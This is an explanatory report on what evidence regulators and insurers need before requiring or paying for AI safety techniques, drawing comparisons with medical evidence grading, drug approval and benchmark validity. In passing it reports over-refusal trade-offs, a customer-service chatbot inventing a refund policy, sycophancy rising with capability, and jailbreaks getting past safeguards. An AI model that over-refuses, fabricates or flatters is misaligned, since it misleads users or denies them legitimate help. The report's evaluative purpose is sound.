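# Evidence Standards for AI Safety Techniques in Regulation and Insurance

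## What it means to require or pay for AI safety measures on evidence

An AI safety technique is a method meant to make an AI system less likely to cause harm. Companies that build AI systems (developers) and companies that use them in a business or service (deployers) already apply many such techniques, mostly voluntarily. A regulator could require some of them by law, and an insurer could reward customers for adopting them or pay for the techniques itself. Either step calls for evidence that the technique works and for an evidence standard, which is a rule about what kind and amount of evidence is enough.

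Safety techniques work in different ways. Adversarial training changes the model itself. Developers collect or invent inputs that make the model misbehave, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round its refusals), and train it to handle them properly. An output filter is a separate program that checks each answer and blocks bad ones before the user sees them, leaving the model unchanged. With monitoring, the deployer logs the running system's inputs and outputs, flags abnormal activity and can shut the system down.

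The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a synthesis by more than 100 independent experts, finds that these safeguards differ in how common, effective and proven in the real world they are. Wide use is a poor guide to strength. Nearly every leading model has gone through adversarial training, yet attackers keep finding new attacks that work, partly because developers can train only against failures they already have examples of. One crowdsourced effort collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Filters and monitors prevent many accidental harms but do worse against attacks designed to defeat them. The second 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded that the effectiveness of current measures is often uncertain and varies across time and applications.

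In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside checks on leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) name users, policymakers, investors and insurers as people who need to verify that promised safeguards exist. A deployer choosing between two products needs to verify this too. But verifying that a safeguard exists does not show how well it works. An auditor can confirm that a company runs a filter on every answer without knowing how many harmful answers the filter stops.

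### From a claim to a decision

Suppose a company advertises that its filter removes 95% of the harmful answers a customer-service chatbot gives. Such chatbots have caused real harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI whose lead author works for an AI insurance firm, describes how Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022 and the airline had to honour it.

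The seller's 95% figure is a claim. A regulator or an insurer needs a test of that claim, a grade for how certain the evidence is, and a published review to make a sensible decision.

A tester runs the filter on answers already known to be harmful or harmless and counts its mistakes. The tester may use a fixed set of questions (a benchmark) or deliberately try to make the filter fail (red teaming), and the two methods can give quite different numbers for the same product.

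A certainty grade then records how confident reviewers are in the result. This is separate from the size of the effect, since reviewers can be very sure that a filter does almost nothing. Medicine has long graded evidence this way, and AI researchers have started to adopt the idea. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), a scheme for assessing companies' safety plans, counts evidence as stronger when it has passed peer review and other researchers have replicated it. Expert opinion ranks lower, partly because experts may be biased. According to the rubric, scientific evidence on such new practices will often not exist yet, so reviewers will often have to rely on expert opinion.

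A published review gathers the studies of one technique, including those the seller did not fund, so that regulators and insurers do not each have to start from the seller's marketing material. Listing measures is much easier than grading them. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) extracted 831 distinct measures from 13 documents and sorted them by type rather than effect into four categories, including technical and security controls and operational processes. An entry therefore shows that somebody has recommended a measure, but not whether it works.

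Decision-makers often skip steps in this chain. Insurers who sell AI policies often go straight from a test to a decision, relying on simulations of how likely a model is to make errors, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That may be reasonable when no review exists, but the insurer then carries all the risk that the test was bad.

The decision also needs revisiting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls for evidence that controls remain effective over time as well as under test conditions. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold, since a conclusion that was accurate on the day of the audit may mislead within days or weeks. If the deployer replaces the model behind the chatbot, the 95% figure describes only the previous system.

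### What a regulator can decide

A regulator could act on evidence about the filter by requiring every customer-service chatbot to screen its answers with it. The rule would also apply to firms whose systems no one has tested, so the evidence has to carry over to other models, customers and languages. Other languages are a particular concern because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites findings that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

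Approval is narrower because the regulator examines one system, including its filter, and permits it for a stated use. The average performance of filters matters less than what this filter adds to this chatbot. A filter that caught 95% of the harmful answers from a model without safety training may add little to a model that already refuses most bad requests.

Or the regulator can leave the choice of technique to the developer, impose a general duty, and demand proof when something looks wrong. This suits a field where developers use very different safeguards and have not settled on best practices. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, took a similar approach with a company whose claim closely resembles the one for the imaginary filter. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) concerns software for detecting AI-written text, which Workado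 advertised as over 98% accurate across all types of text from generative AI programs. The agency alleged that the underlying model was accurate only on academic writing and was right about 53% of the time on other AI-generated text. Workado settled, so these remain allegations.

The FTC's final order, approved 3-0, bars Workado from advertising the effectiveness of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence. The FTC's standard is that the evidence be "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". The order governs only the seller's claims and does not require anyone to buy or use a detector. This limits its value as a model for safety, because a company that doesn't advertise would not need any evidence.

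### Two meanings of coverage

The word "coverage" causes confusion when people borrow from medicine. A health insurer that covers a treatment pays for its use. A liability insurer that covers a chatbot pays the deployer's legal costs and damages when the chatbot harms somebody else. "Our insurer covers output filters" could mean that the insurer buys the filter, or that it pays when the filter lets something through. (First-party insurance, which pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as a database that an AI system has deleted, belongs with the second meaning.)

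A regulator can use much of the medical model. It can grade the evidence as medical reviewers do and tie approval to a particular use, so that permission for a shop's chatbot does not extend to one that gives advice on medicines.

Health insurers ask whether a treatment helps enough to justify its price. That question applies to AI safety techniques only where somebody pays for them on another's behalf, such as an insurer that funds monitoring for its customers. Even then the comparison is loose, because a patient who takes a drug gets the benefit, while most of the benefit of a deployer's filter goes to the deployer's customers. The deployer still has to install the filter, pay for it and put up with complaints about blocked answers. It benefits only to the extent that those customers would otherwise have sued or gone elsewhere.

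Medical liability insurers are the closer comparison. A malpractice insurer pays when a doctor injures a patient, so it cares whether a precaution reduces claims. Trout and colleagues describe how American anaesthetists' insurers and professional society responded to rising premiums in the 1970s by pooling claims data and working out safer practices. Anaesthetists who adopted these practices got premium reductions of 15–25%. A chatbot insurer could copy this fairly directly. It could also use graded studies, but it would judge safety measures by their effect on its payouts, which don't include harm that never leads to a claim.

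### What an insurer can decide

The premium is the price a policyholder pays up front for cover, usually by the year. The policy limit is the most an insurer will pay out, typically for all claims in that year. An exclusion is a type of loss that the policy expressly does not cover. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Adverse selection occurs when an insurer charges everyone the same price and attracts the riskiest customers, because careful firms find the price too high and stay away.

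An insurer's bluntest response to weak evidence is to turn the deployer down or sell it a policy that excludes AI. The National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes a standard form for US general liability policies that removes coverage for injury and property damage arising from generative AI.

An insurer can also make cover conditional. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* notes that some AI policies pay only for a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A deployer that switches models mid-year may therefore lose its cover. Conditions partly address moral hazard. A safety filter annoys customers whenever it blocks a harmless answer, and an insured deployer has less reason to resist turning it down.

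Insurers can reduce adverse selection by basing prices on evidence of safety measures. Trout and colleagues compare two voice agents that handle financial advice and look alike from outside, but only one has strong output filtering and human oversight. Suppose the safer agent costs an insurer an average of $10,000 a year in claims and the other costs $50,000. At a single premium of $30,000, the careful deployer overpays by $20,000 and leaves, and the insurer loses $20,000 on each remaining policy. Evidence about the filters lets the insurer charge the two deployers different prices and keep both as customers.

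Finally, the insurer can pay for the filter, expecting to save more than that in claims. This needs stronger evidence than a discount does. A discount makes sense if firms with filters have fewer claims for any reason, even if only because careful firms are the ones that buy filters. Giving a filter to a careless firm pays off only if the filter itself prevents losses. A regulator considering a general requirement is in the same position, since it would also be putting filters into firms that did not choose them.

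### What each would need to know about the 95%

Neither a regulator nor an insurer should rely on a filter's advertised catch rate without learning how the seller defined a harmful answer. A filter that looks for abuse and dangerous instructions would probably have passed Air Canada's invented refund policy, which was presumably polite and plausible. Both also need to know who ran the test, which answers it used, and how many there were. If the filter caught nineteen of twenty harmful answers, the seller can truthfully advertise a 95% catch rate, but with so few answers the true rate could be near 75%.

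A removal rate also leaves out false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports them for a filter built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model to stop jailbreaks. The filter refused 0.05% of live queries, against 0.38% for an earlier version. On a chatbot that handles a million queries a month, that would mean 500 refusals instead of 3,800, most of them presumably of harmless requests. Red teams found one high-risk weakness, a rate of 0.005 per thousand queries, which implies about 200,000 queries. They found no single jailbreak that could draw answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. The paper also compares how much computation each version uses. These are the developer's own figures, and they concern a different danger from bad customer service, but a reader can at least see how often the filter refuses queries, how much computation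 it uses and how hard people tried to beat it.

Beyond this common ground a regulator would want to know:

- whether the result holds for the other chatbots and languages that a rule would reach, and not only for the seller's test system;
- which customers bear the remaining 5%, and which ones lose service when the filter blocks a legitimate question;
- whether some cheaper measure does as well, given that a requirement would push firms towards this one;
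- how an inspector could check that a deployer keeps the filter switched on, at the setting the seller tested.

An insurer would share the last of these concerns and otherwise ask mostly about money:

- **What the missed answers cost.** Suppose the chatbot produces 1,000 harmful answers, the filter stops 950 that would have cost $20 each, and the 50 it misses cost $5,000 each. It has removed 95% of the harmful answers and about 7% of the losses.
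- **Whether the policy would have paid anyway.** Trout and colleagues recommend excluding, for now, losses that come from defects in the underlying model, including invented facts. Under such an exclusion a filter that stops invented refunds saves the insurer little or nothing.
- **What the chatbot can do.** A system that only talks has less room for expensive mistakes than one that issues refunds itself, and a human who reviews large payments changes the sum again.
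- **How many other policyholders use the same filter.** One new way round it could produce claims from all of them in the same week.

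## How medicine grades evidence and ties approval and payment to it

In medicine, reviewers grade the studies of a treatment, a regulator decides whether a company may sell it, and public health services or health insurers decide whether to pay for it. Each applies its own evidence standard, so a regulator may approve a drug that insurers refuse to cover.

### How reviewers grade evidence

The most widely used grading system is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which more than 100 organisations have adopted, including the World Health Organization. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) sets out the GRADE procedure for Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews, which gather and combine the research on a question.

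Reviewers grade the certainty of the evidence for each outcome separately, as high, moderate, low or very low. A drug can have high-certainty evidence that it relieves pain and very low-certainty evidence about whether it causes strokes.

The starting grade depends on the type of study. Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers compare people who happened to get the treatment with people who did not, starts at low, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Comparing firms that chose to buy safety filters with firms that did not raises the same problem. With a newer tool, some reviewers start observational studies at high and then mark them down for the lack of randomisation, nearly always by two levels, to low.

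Reviewers then look for five reasons to mark the evidence down. Each usually costs one level, or two if the problem is very serious:

- Risk of bias: flaws in the studies could have pushed the result one way, for instance because patients knew which treatment they were getting or many of them dropped out.
- Inconsistency: the studies gave widely different results and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the studies used different patients, treatments, comparisons or outcomes from the ones that matter for the decision. Evidence on a surrogate outcome, something easy to measure that stands in for the harm itself, can lose a level here.
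- Imprecision: the studies had so few participants or events that the true effect could be anything from useful to nil.
- Publication bias: researchers or companies have probably left studies with disappointing results unpublished. Fourteen trials of flavonoids for haemorrhoids found large benefits, but they had only 1,432 patients between them and sponsors were heavily involved in most, so reviewers had reason to wonder what else was in the drawer.

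Two of the three things that can raise a grade, mainly for observational studies, are a large effect and a dose-response pattern. Cyclists who wore helmets had about 70% lower odds of a head injury, an effect so large that it is hard to explain by helmet-wearers being more careful. In a dose-response pattern, larger doses go with larger effects. The painkiller rofecoxib was associated with a 33% higher risk of heart problems at doses below 25 mg a day and a 119% higher risk above that.

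Reviewers can also give evidence a higher rating when the likely biases would have made the measured effect smaller. A review covering 38 million patients found higher death rates in for-profit hospitals than in not-for-profit ones. The not-for-profit hospitals probably had sicker patients, so the real gap may well be larger than measured.

### Grading one review: stockings on long flights

Schünemann and colleagues illustrate the method with a Cochrane review of whether compression stockings prevent blood clots on flights of more than six hours. It covers nine trials with 2,821 passengers.

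| Outcome | Without stockings | With stockings | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-vein clots without symptoms | 10 per 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 | High | No serious problem |
| Clots in veins near the skin | 13 per 1,000 | 6 per 1,000 | Moderate | The results do not rule out a small increase |
| Leg swelling, scored 0 to 10 | 6 to 9 | 4.7 points lower | Low | Nobody had validated the score, and the measurement was not blind |
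| Clots with symptoms, clots in the lungs, deaths | 0 in all 2,821 passengers | | No estimate | No events to compare |

The figures for symptomless clots are for low-risk passengers; for high-risk passengers, such as those with a previous clot, the reviewers estimate a fall from 20 per 1,000 to 2. *Venous thromboembolism prophylaxis on flights*, a review for doctors, reports that a later version with 11 trials and 2,906 passengers reached the same three grades.

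The only outcome with high-grade evidence is a surrogate, symptomless clots. These matter to passengers mostly because a clot can grow, break off and block an artery in the lungs. None of the 2,821 passengers had this happen, which suggests a true rate below roughly one in 940 but doesn't show whether stockings lower it. Anyone who tests a safety technique against rare, serious harm will have the same problem.

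A recommendation to wear the stockings can be strong or weak, depending on the quality of the evidence and on how the benefits compare with the drawbacks (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, *GRADE guidelines 1*, 2011). Stockings are cheap, and passengers had no complaints about side effects in the four trials where they were asked, so even a modest benefit may be worth having. The American College of Chest Physicians suggests them for long-haul passengers at high risk. If stockings cost as much as a cancer drug, the advice would probably be different, even though the evidence would have the same grades.

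### What the FDA requires before a drug goes on sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a legal test rather than GRADE grades. The company must supply "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies. For decades the FDA usually took this to mean two successful trials. *One and Done*, a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, points out that the statute has allowed one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997.

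In February 2026, two senior FDA officials made one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence the default for drug approval. Their article, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), lists what can count as confirmatory evidence, including animal studies, knowledge of how the drug works, results in a related disease and data from other drugs of the same class. Practice had already moved this way. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 approvals most often rested on one study.

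Dropping the second trial lets many more useless drugs through. The usual threshold is a one-sided p-value of 0.025, so a useless drug passes a single trial by luck one time in 40 and two independent trials one time in 1,600. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work and that a trial detects a working drug 80% of the time. With one trial each, 80 working drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so more than a fifth of the approvals are mistakes. Requiring a second trial leaves 64 working drugs and, on average, less than one useless one, but it costs a lot of money and rejects another 16 drugs that work.

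The FDA seems to be aware of this problem. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the 0.025 threshold may be too lax for a drug that was unlikely to work in the first place. The FDA may also sometimes accept weaker results. Companies must show that the confirmatory evidence is strong enough to replace the missing trial.

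The policy may not be settled. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes former officials who objected to how the agency developed and announced it. Prasad and Makary have since left the agency (BioSpace, *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA's return to reliability*). The guidance the FDA published in June was still a draft, with comments due by 22 September (Mondaq, *FDA Revises Draft Guidance On Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness*, 2026).

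### Accelerated approval on surrogate outcomes

Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate outcome that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails. Accelerated approval dates from the HIV/AIDS crisis, when patients were dying while they waited for full trials.

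*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) explains that a change in a surrogate after treatment has to predict a change in how patients feel, function or survive. Correlation with the disease is not enough. LDL cholesterol has passed this test for heart disease, so the FDA accepts it for ordinary approval. The distance a patient can walk in six minutes has not passed it, though companies use it in developing drugs for some rare diseases.

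The pathway has done a lot of good by giving patients early access to HIV drugs and to the leukaemia drug imatinib. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs gained 263,000 life years for 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each.

*30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, by Friends of Cancer Research, counts 344 accelerated approvals that the FDA granted from June 1992 to December 2024, treating each use of a drug separately. Of these, 189 became full approvals, 45 were withdrawn and 110 were still unresolved. About one in five of the 234 resolved approvals was withdrawn.

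That probably understates the failure rate. Withdrawals have been slow for some diseases other than cancer, so some of the 110 open cases may be failed drugs that have not yet been withdrawn. Full approval also doesn't always mean that a drug has been shown to lengthen or improve life. Critics have objected to cancer drugs whose confirmatory evidence came from trials without a control group or from another surrogate, such as the time before a tumour grows.

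It is harder to judge how many confirmatory trials are late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed the original completion date. Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that supports the accelerated approval pathway, argues that most open cases are on schedule because 87 of the 110 were less than about five years old. But a case's age doesn't show whether its trial is on schedule. Checking trials against their original completion dates, as the inspector general did, seems the better test, although those findings are now four years old.

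Approval itself contributes to the delay, because patients who can get a drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo. A 2022 law therefore lets the FDA require the confirmatory trial to be under way by the time it grants approval. The law also gives the FDA a faster way to withdraw drugs and makes companies report progress every 180 days instead of once a year. A regulator that gave AI systems conditional approval would face a similar problem, since a deployer that already has permission gains little from finishing the tests.

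The Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm prompted much of this reform. The FDA approved it in June 2021 because it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, though it was very uncertain whether this slowed the disease. Three of the FDA's outside advisers resigned over the decision. Biogen, the manufacturer, initially charged $56,000 a year per patient.

### How payers decide after approval

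Before paying for an approved drug, a payer uses health technology assessment to determine whether the drug is better than what it already buys, and by enough to justify the price. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does these assessments. It commonly measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in perfect health as one and a year in poor health as less. For many years, NICE generally recommended treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY gained.

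NICE also has an Evidence Standards Framework for digital health tools, which it first published in 2018 and revised in 2022 to cover AI. The framework sorts tools by what they do:

- Tier A tools save staff time or money and have no direct effect on patients' health, such as software that manages appointments.
- Tier B tools give people information, let them record their symptoms or help them communicate with health workers.
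- Tier C tools diagnose or treat a condition, or guide decisions about care.

NICE expects more evidence as risk rises, and proof of effectiveness mainly in tier C. Companies and buyers should also agree on how to track a tool's performance over time. The framework is guidance for them and does not amount to approval. Sorting by function would suit chatbots quite well, since the same model can book an appointment in one product and suggest a diagnosis in another.

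Medicare, the US public insurer for people aged 65 and over, pays for some promising but unproven treatments only if the patient joins an approved study or the doctor sends data to a registry. This policy is called coverage with evidence development. From 2005 to 2018, for example, Medicare paid for many implanted heart defibrillators only if hospitals reported their cases.

Medicare used the same tool on Aduhelm. In April 2022 it decided that if a drug of this type had only accelerated approval, as Aduhelm did, it would pay only for patients in randomised trials. If the drug had full approval, Medicare would pay when doctors prescribed it and reported results to a registry. Although the regulator had let Aduhelm onto the market, Medicare's decision largely kept it from patients. Biogen gave up on the drug in 2024, before finishing the confirmatory trial.

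### Germany's prescribed health apps

The closest medical comparison for AI safety products is a German scheme for health apps known as DiGA. Since 2020 German doctors have been able to prescribe these apps for conditions such as depression, obesity and tinnitus, and public health insurers have had to pay for them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) has three months to assess an app's data protection, technical quality, ease of use and benefit to patients.

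An app in a low-risk class can get a provisional listing without proof of benefit. Its maker then has 12 months, or 24 at most, to produce the proof, and insurers pay for the app in the meantime. If the maker fails to do so, BfArM should remove the app from the list. Makers of apps in the higher risk class IIb have to prove benefit before BfArM lists their apps at all.

GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the association of the public health insurers, counted what had happened by the end of 2025. BfArM had listed 74 apps. Only 14 had proof from the start, and the other 60 began on provisional listings:

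| Outcome for the 60 provisional apps | Number |
|---|---|
| Confirmed and permanently listed | 34 |
| Struck off without proof of benefit | 16 |
| Still on trial | 10 |

Nearly a third of the 50 settled cases failed, and about one in five of the confirmed apps kept only part of its original listing. BfArM removed seven apps in 2025, the most in any year, and added six.

SVDGV's *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026), from the app makers' own association, cites an analysis which found that the makers of permanently listed apps had all submitted randomised trials. These are small software companies, yet they offered more evidence than most sellers of AI safety products can, presumably in part because they had the prospect of a guaranteed buyer.

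The scheme has gone wrong on payment. The maker sets its own price for the first year, and prices have ranged from €119 to €2,077.40. The 40 prices negotiated by insurers or fixed by an arbitration board averaged €227, down from €552. Negotiated prices apply from the 13th month, but insurers can't negotiate until the trial period is over, so they pay the maker's price and claim the difference back later. If an app fails, they can reclaim everything they paid from the 13th month on, but nothing from the first year. Insurers have spent nearly €8 million on first-year payments for apps that BfArM later delisted.

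Insurers will never receive some of the refunds, because nine makers have filed for insolvency. For example, BfArM provisionally listed sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraines, in October 2022 and removed it 24 months later for lack of proof. A court ordered BfArM to relist the app while the maker's case continued, and insurers kept paying €690 per prescription. The maker became insolvent in February 2025. BfArM removed the app again in January 2026 after a higher court's decision, leaving insurers with possible claims of more than €10 million that they do not expect to recover.

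GKV-Spitzenverband, the payer, wants Germany to abolish provisional listing. BVMed, a trade association for medical technology companies, calls the insurers' conclusions one-sided and suggests that opaque or very demanding requirements may explain some of the failures. Both sides might be right. The 34 confirmed apps are some evidence that a trial period can produce proof, while the unpaid refunds are a pricing problem. Charging the negotiated price from the first day, which the insurers also want, would fix much of that problem without ending provisional listing.

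Since January 2026, price agreements have had to tie part of the payment to results. The health ministry has also drafted rules requiring makers to report how often patients use an app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their own health. Reporting would begin in April 2027. Insurers and makers both oppose the plan, arguing that it adds bureaucracy and produces no useful knowledge. Their criticism of the measure has some merit, because patients who dislike an app stop using it and may not answer the questions.

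### What the system relies on

This system works partly because a drug is a stable product. A tablet that passed its trial in 2016 contains the same ingredient today, so the trial still applies, whereas a test of a chatbot stops applying once the deployer replaces the model.

The FDA also approves a drug for a defined group of patients, those with a particular disease, and the company needs new evidence to add another disease. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug to the patients it is meant for. A customer-service chatbot, by contrast, has to deal with anyone who types into it, including people trying to break it.

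Medical outcomes such as deaths and strokes are also measurable, and hospitals record them independently of drug companies. Medicine also struggles when the right outcome is in dispute. In July 2026, the FDA and the drugmaker Capricor disagreed in front of the FDA's advisers about which outcome and which statistical plan should be used to judge a treatment for muscular dystrophy. The advisers voted 9–3 against the treatment, and some called the data "very fragile".

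Disputes like that would be worse without trial registration. Drug companies have to register most trials publicly and post the results, which makes it harder to change a trial's chosen outcome afterwards or hide a failure. Kaplan found that results took longer to post, on average, than the one-year legal limit, but outsiders can at least see what is missing. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, used a public FDA database to identify confirmatory trials that were overdue in January 2026. If a company tests its filter in five ways and advertises the best result, outsiders have no comparable record of the other four.

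Finally, medicine has payers with purchasing power. German insurers cut the average app price by 59% because app makers need insurers' payments, and Medicare could restrict access to a drug that the FDA had approved. Most AI deployers buy safety filters individually, and few are large enough customers to make the seller run a trial.

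## Measuring how much harm a safety technique prevents

The effect of a safety technique is the difference between the harm that happens with it and the harm that would have happened without it. Both cases should include every other safeguard, since a deployer is choosing whether to add the technique to those. The estimate should be reported alongside any loss of usefulness, because a chatbot that refuses every question does no harm but is useless. For example, a full report on the customer-service filter might include that, per million answers, it prevents 950 invented refunds and blocks 1,000 legitimate answers.

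Regulators and insurers need an absolute figure for how much harm a safety technique prevents, such as the number of cases. A review of flight stockings, for example, reported clots per 1,000 passengers. A relative figure such as "95% fewer" isn't enough, because a 95% cut in something that almost never happens prevents very few cases.

### Why "95% blocked" is not an effect

The advertised figure leaves out how often the chatbot would have gone wrong, how many good answers the filter blocks, and whether the harm happens anyway by another route. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a month, and its filter stops 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest:

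| Harmful answers without the filter | Harmful answers stopped | Harmless answers blocked | Harmless answers blocked per harmful one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | about 1 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 1,000 | about 105 |

The filter is clearly worth using in the top row. In the bottom row, it is worth using only if a harmful answer does at least 100 times as much damage as wrongly blocking a harmless one, which could be true for dangerous instructions but probably isn't for rudeness. A deployer can estimate which row applies to it by having people read a random sample of answers, though in the bottom row they would have to read about 100,000 to find one harmful answer.

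Sellers can also raise the catch rate by accepting more false alarms. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which count refusals of harmless requests. A refusal score therefore means little without an over-refusal score from the same system at the same settings.

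A safety technique prevents less harm when people can get the same output from another model. The Air Canada customer whose chatbot invented a refund policy would not have looked for a second chatbot to do the same, so stopping that answer prevents the harm. Somebody who wants dangerous instructions can try another model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave people with little biology experience access to a range of leading models, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. If 80 of every 100 people whom a filter turns away get the same help elsewhere, the filter prevents at most 20 cases. A regulator should count only those 20, but the deployer's insurer can count all 100, because harm done through another company's product would not lead to a claim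 on the deployer's policy.

### Benchmarks as surrogate outcomes

A benchmark score is a surrogate outcome, so it should be validated against actual harm, as LDL cholesterol was validated against heart attacks for heart drugs. For a filter benchmark, that would mean showing that deployers who switch to higher-scoring filters go on to have fewer incidents, which would require incident data from many deployers.

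Without such data, people fall back on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Content validity concerns whether the test covers everything important. A filter benchmark with many examples of abuse but none of invented refunds would lack it. Predictive validity concerns whether scores predict later performance. Convergent validity concerns whether scores agree with other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity concerns whether they agree less with tests of different things.

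Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well benchmark designers attend to all this. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, searched titles and abstracts for benchmarks of language models, and used a model to screen the 2,189 results. A team of 29 expert reviewers then read the survivors and kept 445. Their main findings were:

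- 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it should.
- Under 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones.
- 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers gave "harmlessness" as an example.
- Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

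The last figure matters most directly to a buyer. If one filter scores 95% and another 93% on 300 questions each, chance could easily produce the gap, and most of these articles would not have mentioned this.

Two reviewers who coded the same 46 articles for the review agreed only moderately (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The sample ends in 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Only 8.1% of it concerns alignment, the category closest to safety. Despite these limits, publication at a good conference does not seem to establish that a benchmark is a good surrogate for harm.

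### Safety scores that follow general ability

Another problem with safety benchmarks is that more capable models often score higher on them. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) were the first to document this at scale, in *Safetywashing*. They combined the results of twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. Models with higher capability scores also tended to do better on around half of the safety benchmarks. The correlation was 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 82% for ETHICS, which tests whether it recognises everyday moral norms.

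On other benchmarks, more capable models tended to do worse. Resistance to jailbreaks had a weak to moderate negative correlation with capability, between −28% and −43% depending on the attack. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user seems to think, also increased with capability.

A developer could therefore train a bigger model, add no safety technique, and report a better TruthfulQA score. The bigger model may really be better for users in that respect, but the improvement did not come from a safety technique. Testing the same model with and without the technique is an easy way to isolate the technique's effect. Ren and colleagues doubt that such a convention would hold, because follow-up work has tended to ignore conventions like it, but a regulator could require the test in its evidence standard.

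Two years later, Desai and colleagues tested whether benchmarks with the same label ranked models in the same order, using 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks for general abilities mostly agreed, but those for refusal, detecting unsafe content and bias often did not, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. The pattern held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

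BBQ is a widely used bias benchmark. In a typical question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable". A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge also resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did.

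As Desai and colleagues point out, "refusal" may cover several different abilities, so weak agreement between the benchmarks doesn't prove that they are bad. But it would make a rule requiring "good performance on refusal benchmarks" close to meaningless. The rule would have to name the benchmark, and someone would have to justify the choice.

### How many trials a rare failure takes

Suppose the tester has a good measure of harm and runs the filtered chatbot *n* times without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%, because at any higher rate the chance would be less than 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so the bound is about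 3/*n*.

This shortcut is called the rule of three, and medical researchers have used it since the 1970s. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 300 trials with no failures, the exact bound is 0.99% and the shortcut gives 1%.

Ruling out rare failures takes many trials. A run of 3,000 trials without a failure is still consistent with a failure rate of one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 failures a month for a chatbot that gives a million answers a month. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A system has to be much better than that target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once per million answers would get through three million trials without a failure only 5% of the time, while one that fails once per ten million would do so about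 three-quarters of the time. If one failure occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7 million.

A tester can run a chatbot three million times, though no drug company could recruit three million patients for a trial. Judging the answers is harder. An automatic grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would produce about 3,000 false flags for people to check. A grader that misses half of the real failures doubles the upper bound on the failure rate, from one in a million to two in a million. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises anyone who reads a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

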